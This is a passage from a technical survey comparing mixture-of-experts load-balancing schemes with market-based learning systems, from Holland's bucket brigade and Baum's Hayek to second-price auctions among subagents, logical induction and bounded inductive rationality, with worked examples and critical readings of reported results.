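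Han and Zhong trained 216 models with about a billion parameters each, all with 64 experts and six active per token. They compared the auxiliary loss with three step sizes for the biases and searched over balancing strengths and learning settings. For the best model of each kind, the results were:

| Balancing method | Validation loss | Average deviation from target load |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 3.690 | 0.074 |
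| DeepSeek's fixed step | 3.654 | 0.089 |
| Step shrinking as u/n | 3.682 | 0.089 |
| Step shrinking as u/√n | 3.646 | 0.090 |

Validation loss is prediction error on text outside the training set. DeepSeek's rule cuts perplexity from about 40.0 to 38.6 compared with the auxiliary loss, but leaves the loads slightly less even. The training text, WikiText-103, has a little over 100 million words, so 100,000 batches of this size repeat it about 200 times. Large models train on most of their text far fewer times, and it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for them.

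Other results conflict. Li and colleagues describe an earlier finding that biases alone produced weaker models than the auxiliary loss, but that using both, with less weight on the loss, did better. Wang and Kantarcioglu note that DeepSeek-V3 also combines the biases with a loss, which prevents extreme imbalance within a single sequence. In market terms, the biases act as prices and the loss as a tax, and DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on the biases, with a small role for the loss.

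### Solving for the prices within a batch

DeepSeek's prices need many batches to settle. Sun (2025), in *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, computes them before routing each batch. The method repeats two calculations a few times:

1. For each token, subtract the current prices from its affinity scores and take the (k + 1)th highest result. This is the token's fallback, the best expert it would otherwise miss.
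2. For each expert with q places, calculate how far each token's affinity for it exceeds that token's fallback. Set the expert's price to the (q + 1)th highest of these amounts, or to zero if that amount is negative.

In the example, every token's fallback is initially B, so the amounts for A are 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A has two places, so its price is the third-highest amount, 0.15, and B's price is zero. Repeating the calculation leaves both prices unchanged. Token 3 now scores 0.55 at both experts, and breaking the tie in B's favour gives the same assignment as the auction.

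This pricing rule is close to a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid. If we treat a token's "bid" as the amount by which A improves on the token's fallback, the price is the third-highest bid, because A has two places. The tokens don't submit these bids; a program computes them from the router's table.

Sun tested the method on models with 0.3 and 1.1 billion parameters. The table shows perplexity and how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average expert's during training. The results for Sun's method use the number of repetitions that gave the lowest perplexity.

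| Method | Perplexity, 16 experts | Excess load, 16 experts | Perplexity, 64 experts | Excess load, 64 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | 12.46 | 39% | 10.00 | 72% |
| DeepSeek's biases | 11.13 | 13% | 10.30 | 34% |
| Prices solved in each batch | 10.69 | 6% | 9.91 | 5% |

Sun's method balanced the load from the first batch and took about 13% less training time than the auxiliary loss. The gain in quality is less certain. With 64 experts, two repetitions per batch kept the average excess at 5% but gave a perplexity of 10.69, worse than both other methods. Perplexity reached 9.91 only with 14 repetitions. The average excess was almost the same, so more even loads do not explain the improvement.

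Solving for prices within the batch also brings back BASE's leak, because the prices depend on later tokens in the text. DeepSeek computes its biases only from earlier batches, so the prices are set before a token arrives and the same rule can route one token at a time.

### PMR's congestion prices

*PMR* uses the economic term "congestion price" for its own mechanism. Its router compares each token with a set of prototypes, which are learned reference vectors that all the experts share. A separate table lists scores for how well each prototype goes with each expert. The program subtracts each expert's congestion price from all of that expert's scores, then combines the results into probabilities for the token.

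After each training step, an expert's price rises if its share of the load was above a tolerance band around 1/E and falls if its share was below the band. The change is proportional to how far the share was outside the band, whereas DeepSeek uses a fixed step. The program then subtracts the average price from every price, so an unpopular expert can have a negative price, which is in effect a subsidy.

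PMR raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 1.54, 2.65 and 1.45 percentage points in three small models, compared with an ordinary router and an auxiliary loss. Only part of this is due to the prices. On the smallest model, PMR also ran its new router with the auxiliary loss:

| Router and balancing method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary router, auxiliary loss | 37.83% |
| PMR router, auxiliary loss | 38.78% |
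| PMR router, congestion prices | 39.37% |

The prices account for 0.59 of the 1.54 points, and the other two models have no such breakdown. Even the 0.59 is fragile, because replacing the loss with prices added 2.9 points on ARC-Easy and 2.6 on OpenBookQA, both science tests, but lowered accuracy on three of the seven benchmarks. Both methods also charge for busy experts, so the comparison cannot show what pricing adds over no pricing.

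Another test more directly addresses whether prices affect a finished model. PMR set the prices of the two larger models to zero after training, and the load became less even in every layer. BASE drops its auction after training, but PMR keeps its prices fixed at their last values, and they continue to affect where tokens go.

### Tokens as players in a congestion game

In *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, Mouzouni treats the tokens as players and the experts as roads that slow down with traffic. Let vᵢ be the quality of expert i, μᵢ the share of tokens that use it, and γ the congestion coefficient, which says how much crowding costs. A token's cost for using the expert is γμᵢ − vᵢ. With a further term that rewards spreading tokens out, the game has exactly one equilibrium:

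$$\mu_i \propto e^{\,v_i - \gamma \mu_i}$$

Mouzouni estimated quality from the router's average scores and fitted the coefficient γ to the observed loads. OLMoE, an open model with 64 experts per layer, has public checkpoints from throughout its training. The fitted γ was 13.7 at the earliest checkpoint, rose to between 36 and 39 around steps 30,000 to 40,000, then settled at 24 to 28 and ended at 8.5. Mouzouni interprets this as the router first learning to balance load and later giving up some balance for better matches.

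The auxiliary loss in OLMoE corresponds to a coefficient of only 0.64. If the fitted values are right, most of the pressure towards balance comes from the router's own vectors, which is consistent with the loss's penalty shrinking as loads even out. Mouzouni cautions that no experiment varied the loss to test this.

The game predicts load about as well as a softmax of the same quality estimates with one fitted constant. Its error on new text was 0.199, compared with 0.200 for the softmax. When loads are nearly even, γμᵢ is almost the same for every expert, so subtracting it from the scores barely changes the softmax. Mouzouni also sorted tokens into four clusters with separate quality estimates. A separate softmax for each cluster had an error of 0.133, compared with 0.146 for a game in which all the clusters shared the same congestion.

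Most checkpoints were measured on small samples of 50 texts with 673 tokens in total, or about 84 selections per expert in each layer, and some near the peak were measured on 20 texts. At the end of training, Mouzouni's breakdown by layer gives average coefficients of 11.8 for six layers, 54.4 for four and about zero for the remaining six. The average over all 16 layers is therefore 18, not 8.5. Different text samples may explain the discrepancy, but the size of the final decline is still doubtful. A second model, OpenMoE, showed a rise and the start of a fall over six checkpoints.

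The evidence supports using the coefficient as a rough description of how strongly a router favours balance at different stages. It doesn't show that tokens respond to congestion as players in a game would, because the quality estimates come from the same router whose loads they are supposed to explain, and a formula that doesn't assume a game fits those loads equally well.

### Who pays the price

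With expert biases, tokens buy places at experts, whereas in BASE, experts buy tokens. Both descriptions fit the same assignment. At the final prices in the BASE example, one more place would be worth 0.45 to expert A and 0.15 to expert B. The difference of 0.3 is at the upper end of the range of gaps that balance the load under DeepSeek's rule.

But unlike an ordinary buyer, a token has no budget, so choosing a high-priced expert in one layer doesn't limit its choice of experts in the next. Under DeepSeek's rule, the price also doesn't change how the layer weights the selected experts' outputs. Under PMR it does, because PMR takes its gate weights from the adjusted probabilities, so a busy expert's output counts for less.

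The comparison with a market is even weaker on the seller's side. If experts sold places, a popular expert would earn more as its price rose, but nobody receives the price. When a popular expert's bias falls, the expert gets fewer tokens and therefore less training. A defender can reply that a shadow price needs no recipient, since planners compute such prices for machines and warehouses that never get paid. This is a good reason to call the biases prices, but it doesn't show that routing is a market, because a central planner can use shadow prices without one.

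## The case for minds as markets: subagents that bid for the right to act

Under a router's balancing rule, experts neither pay nor get paid. An older line of research built learning systems from small programs that each bid for the right to act, pay if they win, and earn from what happens next. Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. There, the market assigns credit rather than spreading load. When a reward arrives only at the end of a long series of actions, the system needs a way to determine which earlier actions deserve a share of it.

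### Holland's bucket brigade

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, describes a market inside a program made of rules. Each rule has a condition and an action. The action posts a message, which may satisfy the conditions of other rules. When several rules match at once, they compete, and each one bids

$$b = c \, r \, s$$

Here s is the rule's strength, a number that changes with experience, r measures how specific its condition is, and c is a constant such as 1/8. The highest bidders post their messages. A winner's strength falls by the amount of its bid, and the rules whose messages satisfied its condition share that amount equally. When the environment gives a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it.

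Holland compares a rule to a middleman, who survives only by selling for at least as much as he pays. A rule's strength is therefore both its wealth and an estimate of its usefulness. Suppose c times r is 1/8, so that a rule bids an eighth of its strength, and it earns 10 whenever it acts. At a strength of 40 it bids 5 and makes a net gain of 5, while at 120 it bids 15 and makes a net loss of 5. Its strength settles at 80, where it earns 10 and pays 10 to its suppliers.

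Credit moves back one step each time the sequence repeats, so a rule that acts n steps before the reward needs about n repetitions to benefit. Holland addresses this with a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as going home. This rule receives a share of the final reward, and the next time the plan begins, it passes credit to the rule that started it.

The payments also weed out parasites, which are rules that post the message the next rule is waiting for without making the change in the environment that the next rule also needs. Without that change, the next rule often fails to act, so the parasite often pays its bid and earns nothing.

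Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that this economy has no law of credit conservation, so credit can appear from nothing. Payments do balance in Holland's simplest version, because the suppliers split exactly what the winner pays, but he states no general law for other versions. Schmidhuber's 1987 learning systems imposed such a law, as Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) recount in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. His 1989 neural bucket brigade applied the idea to a neural network, with changes in connection weights as the payments.

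In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) find a different fault. If all active rules share a reward, a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm. They add that Holland's systems rarely sustained chains of more than a few rules.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum designed a system in which one agent at a time owns everything. He named it after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices coordinate knowledge no single person holds. According to Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), the price of the right to act comes to estimate future reward, and a new agent can enter the market only if it is expected to outperform its direct competitors.

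In the version that Baum and Durdanovic describe, an agent is a short computer program with a balance of wealth. The agents need not be intelligent, or even rational. Each auction runs as follows:

1. Every agent simulates its own actions on the current state of the world and computes a number, which serves as its estimate of what the resulting state is worth.
2. It bids that number, or its whole wealth if it has less.
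3. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction.
4. The winner carries out its actions and keeps any reward they bring.
5. It then collects the winning bid of the next auction.

An agent whose wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It gives the copy its starting capital and takes about a tenth of the copy's later profits. The program removes any agent whose wealth drops below its starting capital and returns what is left to the agent that created it. Agents also pay a small tax on the computation they use.

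Baum and Durdanovic designed these rules so that some agent owns everything, every sale is voluntary, and no payment between agents creates or destroys money. The current owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. If agents accept only profitable deals, a newcomer can make money only by raising the total that the world pays to the system. Random programs make unprofitable deals at first, but those that overpay go broke.

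One solution to Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to free one of them, shows how the payments work. Four agents solved the puzzle in five auctions. The gains below exclude the tax and the creators' shares.

| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 6.749 | 7.369 from B | 0.620 |
| 2 | B | 7.369 | 9.208 from C | 1.839 |
| 3 | C | 9.208 | 13.741 from D | 4.533 |
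| 4 | D | 13.741 | 13.853 from itself | 0.112 |
| 5 | D | 13.853 | 13 as reward | −0.853 |

Only the last action earned a reward, yet A, B and C all made a profit, because each left the puzzle in a state that the next agent would pay more for. D overestimated the final state and lost 0.741 over its two turns, though it made money on other puzzles. The gains and losses add up to 6.251, the reward of 13 minus the 6.749 that A paid to the world for the first turn.

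### Hayek in Blocks World

The main test was Blocks World, in which the learner has to copy a stack of coloured blocks. It has three stacks and may move only the top block of a stack, so it often has to move many blocks to reach the one it needs. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, Baum (1999) reports that Hayek solved more complex Blocks World problems than any earlier learning algorithm. With simple features and extra rewards for partial progress, it learned to solve problems of any size.

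The 2000 version received a reward only for a finished copy. In some runs, the agents could call a ready-made function, NumCorrect, that counts how many blocks are correct from the bottom up.

| Learner | With NumCorrect | Without NumCorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Hayek | Almost 90% of 200-block stacks in the best run | Stacks of about 50 blocks |
| Neural network that scores positions | 8 blocks | 4 blocks |
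| Hayek with winners drawn at random in proportion to their bids | At most 6 blocks | No more than 6 blocks |

The neural network had the easier task, because an outside program signaled when the copy was complete. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by mutation and recombination, also received that signal but reached only four or five blocks. It used the same programming language as Hayek's agents, so the language alone doesn't explain Hayek's lead.

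In the runs with NumCorrect, more than 1,000 agents evolved into three types. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the copy, about 1,000 "stackers" each tried a different way to add correct ones, and "closers" declared the job done. Their bids rose with the number of correct blocks their actions would leave, so the stacker that made the most progress usually won. A single solution could take hundreds of agents acting in turn. This is much closer to a market of specialists than the auction in a BASE layer is, because a Hayek agent runs its own program before it bids.

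The control runs are the best evidence that the market rules matter. When the winner was drawn at random in proportion to the bids, cooperation broke down. This rule violates property rights because the owner can no longer refuse a sale by outbidding its rivals. When bugs let agents create money, they evolved to exploit the bugs and stopped solving problems. A heavy tax reduced the population to essentially random programs.

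Results on other puzzles were more modest. Across all runs, Hayek solved 15 of the 40 Rush Hour puzzles, while genetic programming solved none. On Rubik's cube, Hayek got about halfway and then stopped improving because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by mutation. Payments can reward a good agent once it exists, but they don't help find one. Baum and Durdanovic describe the system as largely robust to its settings, but later researchers found it sensitive to them and hard to reproduce.

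### When truthful bidding is an equilibrium

Baum had observed that an agent's ideal bid is its Q-value, the total future reward expected if that agent acts now and the best agents act from then on. If every agent bids its Q-value, the highest bidder is always the best choice. But the winner in Hayek pays its own bid, so it would gain by bidding less, and nobody had proved that self-interested agents would end up bidding their Q-values.

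Chang and colleagues replaced the first-price auction with a second-price auction. Their subagents, which they call primitives, each have two parts. A transformation changes the state of the world, and a bidding policy decides how much to bid in each state. If primitive i wins in state sₜ, its utility is

$$U_i(s_t) = r(s_t, i) + \gamma \max_k b_k(s_{t+1}) - \max_{j \neq i} b_j(s_t)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the winning bid in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor γ, which is at most 1 and makes later income count for less. The last term is the price, which is the highest rival bid. A losing primitive gets zero.

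Q-values form a Nash equilibrium if no primitive can gain by bidding something else while the others bid their Q-values. Suppose every primitive except i bids its Q-value. The winning bid in the next state is then the highest Q-value there. Winning now is worth the immediate reward plus the discounted value of that bid, which equals primitive i's Q-value in the current state. In a second-price auction, no bid does better than bidding what the item is worth, so primitive i cannot gain by bidding anything other than its Q-value.

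For tasks with a fixed last step, Chang and colleagues prove the stronger result that bidding Q-values is the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding strategies that are never better than another and sometimes worse. In the final auction, a primitive's income doesn't depend on any later bid, so no bid does better than the truthful one, whatever the others do. That determines what the state is worth one step earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each step back to the first.

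### Why the market needs clones

For example, two primitives, X and Y, might bid to act in a state where no discounting applies. X earns nothing immediately but leads to a state for which the next bidder will pay 8. Y earns 5 immediately and ends the task. Their Q-values are 8 and 5, and they bid those amounts. X wins, pays 5 and later receives 8, for a gain of 3.

If another primitive, W, acted just before X and brought about this state, W receives X's full bid of 8 under the formula, but X pays only 5. The other 3 units are created from nothing, which is the fault Schmidhuber found in the bucket brigade.

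Worse, X can raise its bid without raising the price it pays. If X bid 20, it would still pay 5, but W would receive 20 for producing a state worth 8. W would then outbid a rival whose action was worth 10, and the system would end up with 8 instead of 10. Chang and colleagues call this kind of inflated valuation a market bubble.

Their remedy is to give every primitive a clone with the same transformation. X and its clone both value the state at 8 and both bid 8, so whichever wins pays W 8. X's earlier gain of 3 came from being the only supplier, and it falls to zero now that a clone can do the same job.

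| | Highest bid | Winner pays | Winner later receives | Winner's gain | W receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| X, its clone and Y | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

In theory, clones don't remove every bad equilibrium. Chang and colleagues give the example of two bidders who value an item at 1 and 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, neither has a reason to change, because the first gets the item for nothing and the second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2. A clone makes such a high bid riskier, because a close rival that also bids high can make the winner pay more than the item is worth.

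### What the primitives learned

In the experiments, a small neural network sets each primitive's bids. It draws them at random from a learned distribution, so a primitive and its clone rarely bid exactly the same amount. Chang and colleagues therefore tried three payment rules:

| Payment rule | Previous winner receives | Current winner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Highest bid | Highest bid |
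| Vickrey | Highest bid | Second-highest bid |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid |

The simplest test had one state and four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Cloned primitives in a second-price auction learned bids closer to these values and chose better actions than primitives without clones did in either a first-price or a second-price auction.

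A harder test used a row of six states with a reward of 0.8 at the far end. None of the systems without clones learned to walk straight there. Among those with clones, the system using the credit-conserving Vickrey rule learned fastest, and its bids were closer to the Q-values than those under the other rule that conserves credit. The plain Vickrey rule produced bubbles even with clones, and the primitive for moving the wrong way eventually outbid the one for moving the right way. In practice, therefore, clones weren't enough without a payment rule that conserves credit.

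Other tests used primitives with more complex skills. In one, the system chose which of six shifts and rotations to apply to a distorted handwritten digit so that a fixed classifier could recognise it, and succeeded about 93% of the time. In another, it chose among trained skills for opening a door and reaching one of two goals. When the reward moved to the other goal, the system adapted faster than a single learner that chose among the same skills. Chang and colleagues suspect that local payments let each part learn separately, but they call their evidence suggestive.

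The theorems show that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learning primitives will reach it. Chang and colleagues leave the dynamics of learning as an open problem. The primitives also learn only how to bid, since their transformations are fixed. They have no wealth, so a primitive can bid any amount regardless of what it has earned and never goes bankrupt. Competition from clones therefore has to provide the discipline that bankruptcy provides in Hayek.

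### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) brings back wealth and bankruptcy, with language-model agents in place of Hayek's short programs. The agents all run on the same language model, with fixed parameters, and differ only in their prompts. One prompt determines whether an agent is eligible to act in the current situation, and another specifies what it should do. Each agent also has a bid and a balance of wealth.

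The eligible agent with the highest bid wins, pays its bid to the previous winner, and acts. The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task. Agents pay rent periodically, and the program removes those that run out of money. It replaces them with mutated copies of the richest agent or with corrected versions of failed ones.

When an agent first becomes eligible, the program sets its bid slightly above the highest competing one, so the newcomer wins and gets a trial. The bid never changes after that. This rule worked better than the three alternatives Qi and colleagues tried: letting the language model choose the bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland did.

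Selection can still push fixed bids towards the right values. Agents that bid more than they earn go bankrupt, while those that bid less make a profit and tend to have offspring, which bid slightly more than their parents and take over their wins. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up no higher than the value of the best available agent, and at most the largest premium a newcomer can add below it. The theorem assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that an agent's average earnings there stay constant, and that near-optimal newcomers keep appearing. The second assumption is questionable because an agent's earnings include the next winner's bid, which changes as agents die and newcomers replace them.

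They tested the system on five tasks. In most, each agent had a handicap, such as access to only one tool or an output limit averaging 128 tokens. They mainly compared the system with ReAct, a single agent with full access to the task; GEA, a group of agents that improve by sharing experience; OpenEvolve, which evolves programs; and DOSA, a specialised method for hardware design.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
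|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems, with Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent |
| Finance-Agent-Bench, questions about company filings | 60.0% | 45.0% for ReAct, 50.0% for GEA |
| FrontierScience-Research, open-ended science questions | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% and 5.0% for GEA |
| Chip design, energy multiplied by delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for ReAct, 80.2 for DOSA |
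| Cloudcast, cost of moving data (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for OpenEvolve |

The headline claim on MATH, that handicapped agents rose from 15.9% to 57.0% and overtook the unrestricted agent, is based on their best run, and their average run did worse than the unrestricted agent. The finance and chip-design results support the claim better, although the lead over ReAct in chip design is only 9%.

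For the comparison with routing, the most useful result comes from removing parts of the system on the finance task:

| Version | Average accuracy | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without copies of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowers performance by 4.5 points on average, while removing the corrected agents lowers it by 26.5. Picking the highest bidder, the step most like routing, therefore contributes least, and most of the benefit comes from replacing bad agents and copying good ones. A defender of the market can answer that agents are judged good or bad by their wealth, so payments still guide the replacement. Even so, routing has no equivalent step, since a mixture-of-experts layer normally keeps the same experts throughout training.

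Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with access to every financial tool, to see whether it would take over. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent while the specialists kept growing. Cartels are a more serious risk, because agents that pay one another inflated prices can survive together as long as the group as a whole doesn't lose money. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such a group might even become a monopoly.

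After the market has shaped the agents during training, the system freezes the population and stops all payments. The fixed bids still decide which eligible agent acts, much as PMR's final prices continue to affect where tokens go.

### One right to act, or many goods

All these systems except Holland's sell the right to act to one winner at a time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, argue that this is too narrow. They call it a deep market, because a single good, the state of the whole world, passes from agent to agent. Every bidder has to value that whole state, even if its skill concerns only a small part of it, whereas a steelmaker in a real economy needs to know the price of iron ore but not the value of everything else.

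Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's alternative, a wide market, divides the state into separate goods. Many agents can then act at once, each buying, transforming and selling only the goods it works with. This allows more specialisation but makes it harder to set prices by auction, because the value of one good may depend on which others an agent holds. Finding prices that match supply and demand for all goods at once is often intractable. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume an algorithm that finds these prices, and they leave open how to express standard reinforcement learning problems as wide markets.

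Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a deep market can reproduce the output of an ordinary neural network. Their proof treats each layer as an agent's action and gives wealth only to the agents whose actions match the network's layers. This is weak support for the view that networks are markets, because the proof chooses the winners in advance instead of letting them earn their wealth. They also note that the market would train by transferring wealth, not by gradient descent.

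The criticism matters for mixture-of-experts layers because a layer like DeepSeek-V3's adds up the outputs of several experts for each token. A wide market is closer to this, but it requires each agent to own a separate part of the result, and the sum isn't divided that way. If the experts shared a reward equally, they would have the problem Baum and Durdanovic found in Holland's system, where a harmful rule could profit just by being active at the right moment.

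## The case for minds as markets: traders and hypotheses

Hayek and its successors are programs that their designers built and tested. Two models from agent foundations, the theory of ideal and bounded agents, instead use markets to define what it means for a reasoner with limited computing power to believe or choose well. Theorems, rather than test scores, support these definitions.

### Logical induction: prices as beliefs

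Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. An ideal reasoner must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never computed the digit.

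In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues propose a reasoner whose beliefs are market prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the reasoner posts a price for each sentence, with 75 cents representing a belief of 75%. Traders see all past and current prices, and buy or sell at the current ones. Meanwhile, a deductive process, such as a theorem prover, keeps adding to a list of proven sentences.

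Some shares never pay out, because nobody ever proves or refutes the sentence. The model therefore values a trader's holdings in every world that is still possible. A world labels each sentence true or false, and on day n it is possible if it fits the list Dₙ of sentences proven so far. Let Tᵢ be the trader's purchases and sales on day i, including the cash it paid or received, and let W(·) be their value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

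$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ possible on day } n \Big\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not.

For example, suppose a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always costs 50 cents, and a trader buys one every day. Before the proof appears, the trader might lose 50 cents per share. Afterwards, every share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

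The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can work out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, states the main theorem that for any deductive process, some computable sequence of beliefs meets the criterion.

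Many properties of good reasoning follow. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents each time at limited risk, so prices must settle down. By similar arguments, prices become logically consistent in the limit, and they come to reflect patterns among provable sentences long before those sentences are proved.

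Traders can profit without knowing whether a sentence is true. If a sentence costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents, and together they are worth a dollar whichever is true. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this a key difference from the usual way of combining experts, in which every expert has to predict the world.

### What a trader's wealth records

The proof of the theorem builds a market by simulating all the traders inside one program. On day n, the program works as follows:

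1. For every trader k that has joined by day n, and every whole number b, it makes a copy of the trader that can lose at most b dollars in any world still possible.
2. It adds up the copies' orders, giving each a weight of 2 to the power −(k + b).
3. It searches for prices at which the combined order would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

Over all days, the combined order gains less than a dollar, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined order would too, so no trader can. The search in step 3 succeeds because the model allows only orders that change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must therefore do neither at some price in between.

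A copy's wealth in a given world is its budget b plus the value of its past trades there. Suppose a trader with no earlier trades orders ten shares of an unsettled sentence at 50 cents each, risking 5 dollars. Its copy with a budget of 2 dollars buys only four shares and never trades again, even if the sentence later turns out to be true, because the full order would have exceeded its budget. The copy with a budget of 6 dollars buys all ten and keeps trading, but its orders have one-sixteenth of the weight of the first copy's. Gains increase the amount a copy can risk, so one that starts with 2 dollars and gains 3 in every possible world can then risk 5.

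A trader's wealth measures how well it has done in the least favourable world that the proofs so far allow. Wealth limits how much the trader can risk but doesn't scale its orders, because the weights never change.

A single program computes all the bids and prices in this market, and it finds the prices by brute-force search. Routing also relies on one program to compute its bids and prices, which is one objection to calling it a market. Unlike a router's balancing rule, though, this market gives each trader its own account, and a trader's results determine how far it can move prices later.

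Logical induction is an idealized model, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". The algorithm is extremely slow, and no computable formula gives the time it will take to become confident of a given provable sentence. Unlike Hayek's agents, which compete for the right to act, its traders compete over beliefs, and the algorithm makes no decisions.

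### Hypotheses that promise a reward

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), hypotheses bid for the right to choose. In each of a series of decision problems, the agent picks one option from a finite set and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory assigns no reward to the options the agent passes over, which avoids a paradox when the environment can predict the agent. Suppose one option has a reward of 0.5 and another has a reward of 1, but only if the agent turns it down. An agent that knew both rewards would always prefer the option it was not going to take.

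A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option for each problem and promises a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward, and it rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than that estimate. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if it keeps rejecting a hypothesis forever, it must have tested that hypothesis by following its advice, and the results must justify the rejection. If M is the set of test rounds, rₜ the reward and hₜ the promise, the hypothesis's record

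$$\sum_{t \in M,\; t \le T} (r_t - h_t)$$

must fall towards minus infinity over the rounds T in which the agent rejects it.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each round runs as follows:

1. Every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.
2. It bids the promised amount, or its whole wealth if it has less.
3. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the recommended option and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
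4. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
5. Every hypothesis, whether it won or lost, receives a small allowance.

The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time. A bankrupt hypothesis can therefore always accumulate enough for another test, though the waits grow longer.

Suppose hypothesis A always promises 0.9, but the option it recommends yields 0.2. B promises 0.5 and its option yields 0.5. C promises 0.6 and its option yields 0.7. Each hypothesis receives an allowance of 0.06/t in round t. To keep the example short, A starts with 0.80, B with 0.60 and C with 0.49, although in the published construction every hypothesis starts with nothing.

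| Round | Bids of A, B, C | Winner | Reward | Wealth afterwards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.50, 0.49 | A | 0.2 | 0.26, 0.66, 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.26, 0.50, 0.55 | C | 0.7 | 0.29, 0.69, 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.29, 0.50, 0.60 | C | 0.7 | 0.31, 0.71, 0.85 |

In round 1, A can't afford its full promise and bids all it has. It pays 0.80, earns 0.20 and receives an allowance of 0.06, which leaves it with 0.26. The same allowance raises C's wealth to 0.55, just enough to beat B in round 2. C then earns more than it pays, and by round 3 it can afford its full promise.

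A still promises 0.9 but has too little money to outbid C. If the others keep bidding as in round 3, A needs about 440 rounds of allowances before it can. It then loses most of its money again, and its next test comes at about round 350,000.

The closest counterpart in a router is DeepSeek's bias, which also brings neglected experts back into use, but does so regardless of how well they handle their tokens. By contrast, a hypothesis that wins its test keeps its influence only if the reward justifies its bid.

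### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose some option guarantees a reward of at least Lₜ in every round, and a program within the hypotheses' time limit can both identify that option and compute Lₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a boundedly rational inductive agent then earns at least as much as the guarantee on average in the long run:

$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t - L_t) \;\ge\; 0$$

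This is because one hypothesis recommends this option and promises a reward of exactly Lₜ. The reward is never less than promised, so the hypothesis's record never falls below zero, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, then, the agent's estimate is at least Lₜ. The agent's estimates don't exceed its rewards on average, so its rewards must also be at least Lₜ on average.

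A similar theorem covers options whose payoffs look random to any reasoner with the agent's computing power. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of π. If those digits are as unpredictable as they seem, the agent learns to take the sure payment when it is above 0.5 and the digit when it is below.

The guarantees hold only in the limit, so the agent may perform badly for a very long time. They are also myopic, because the agent maximises only the current round's reward. A Hayek agent can earn money by setting up a good position for the next agent, but a hypothesis in this auction can't. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, promise a reward of 1 for a different option, and never be tested.

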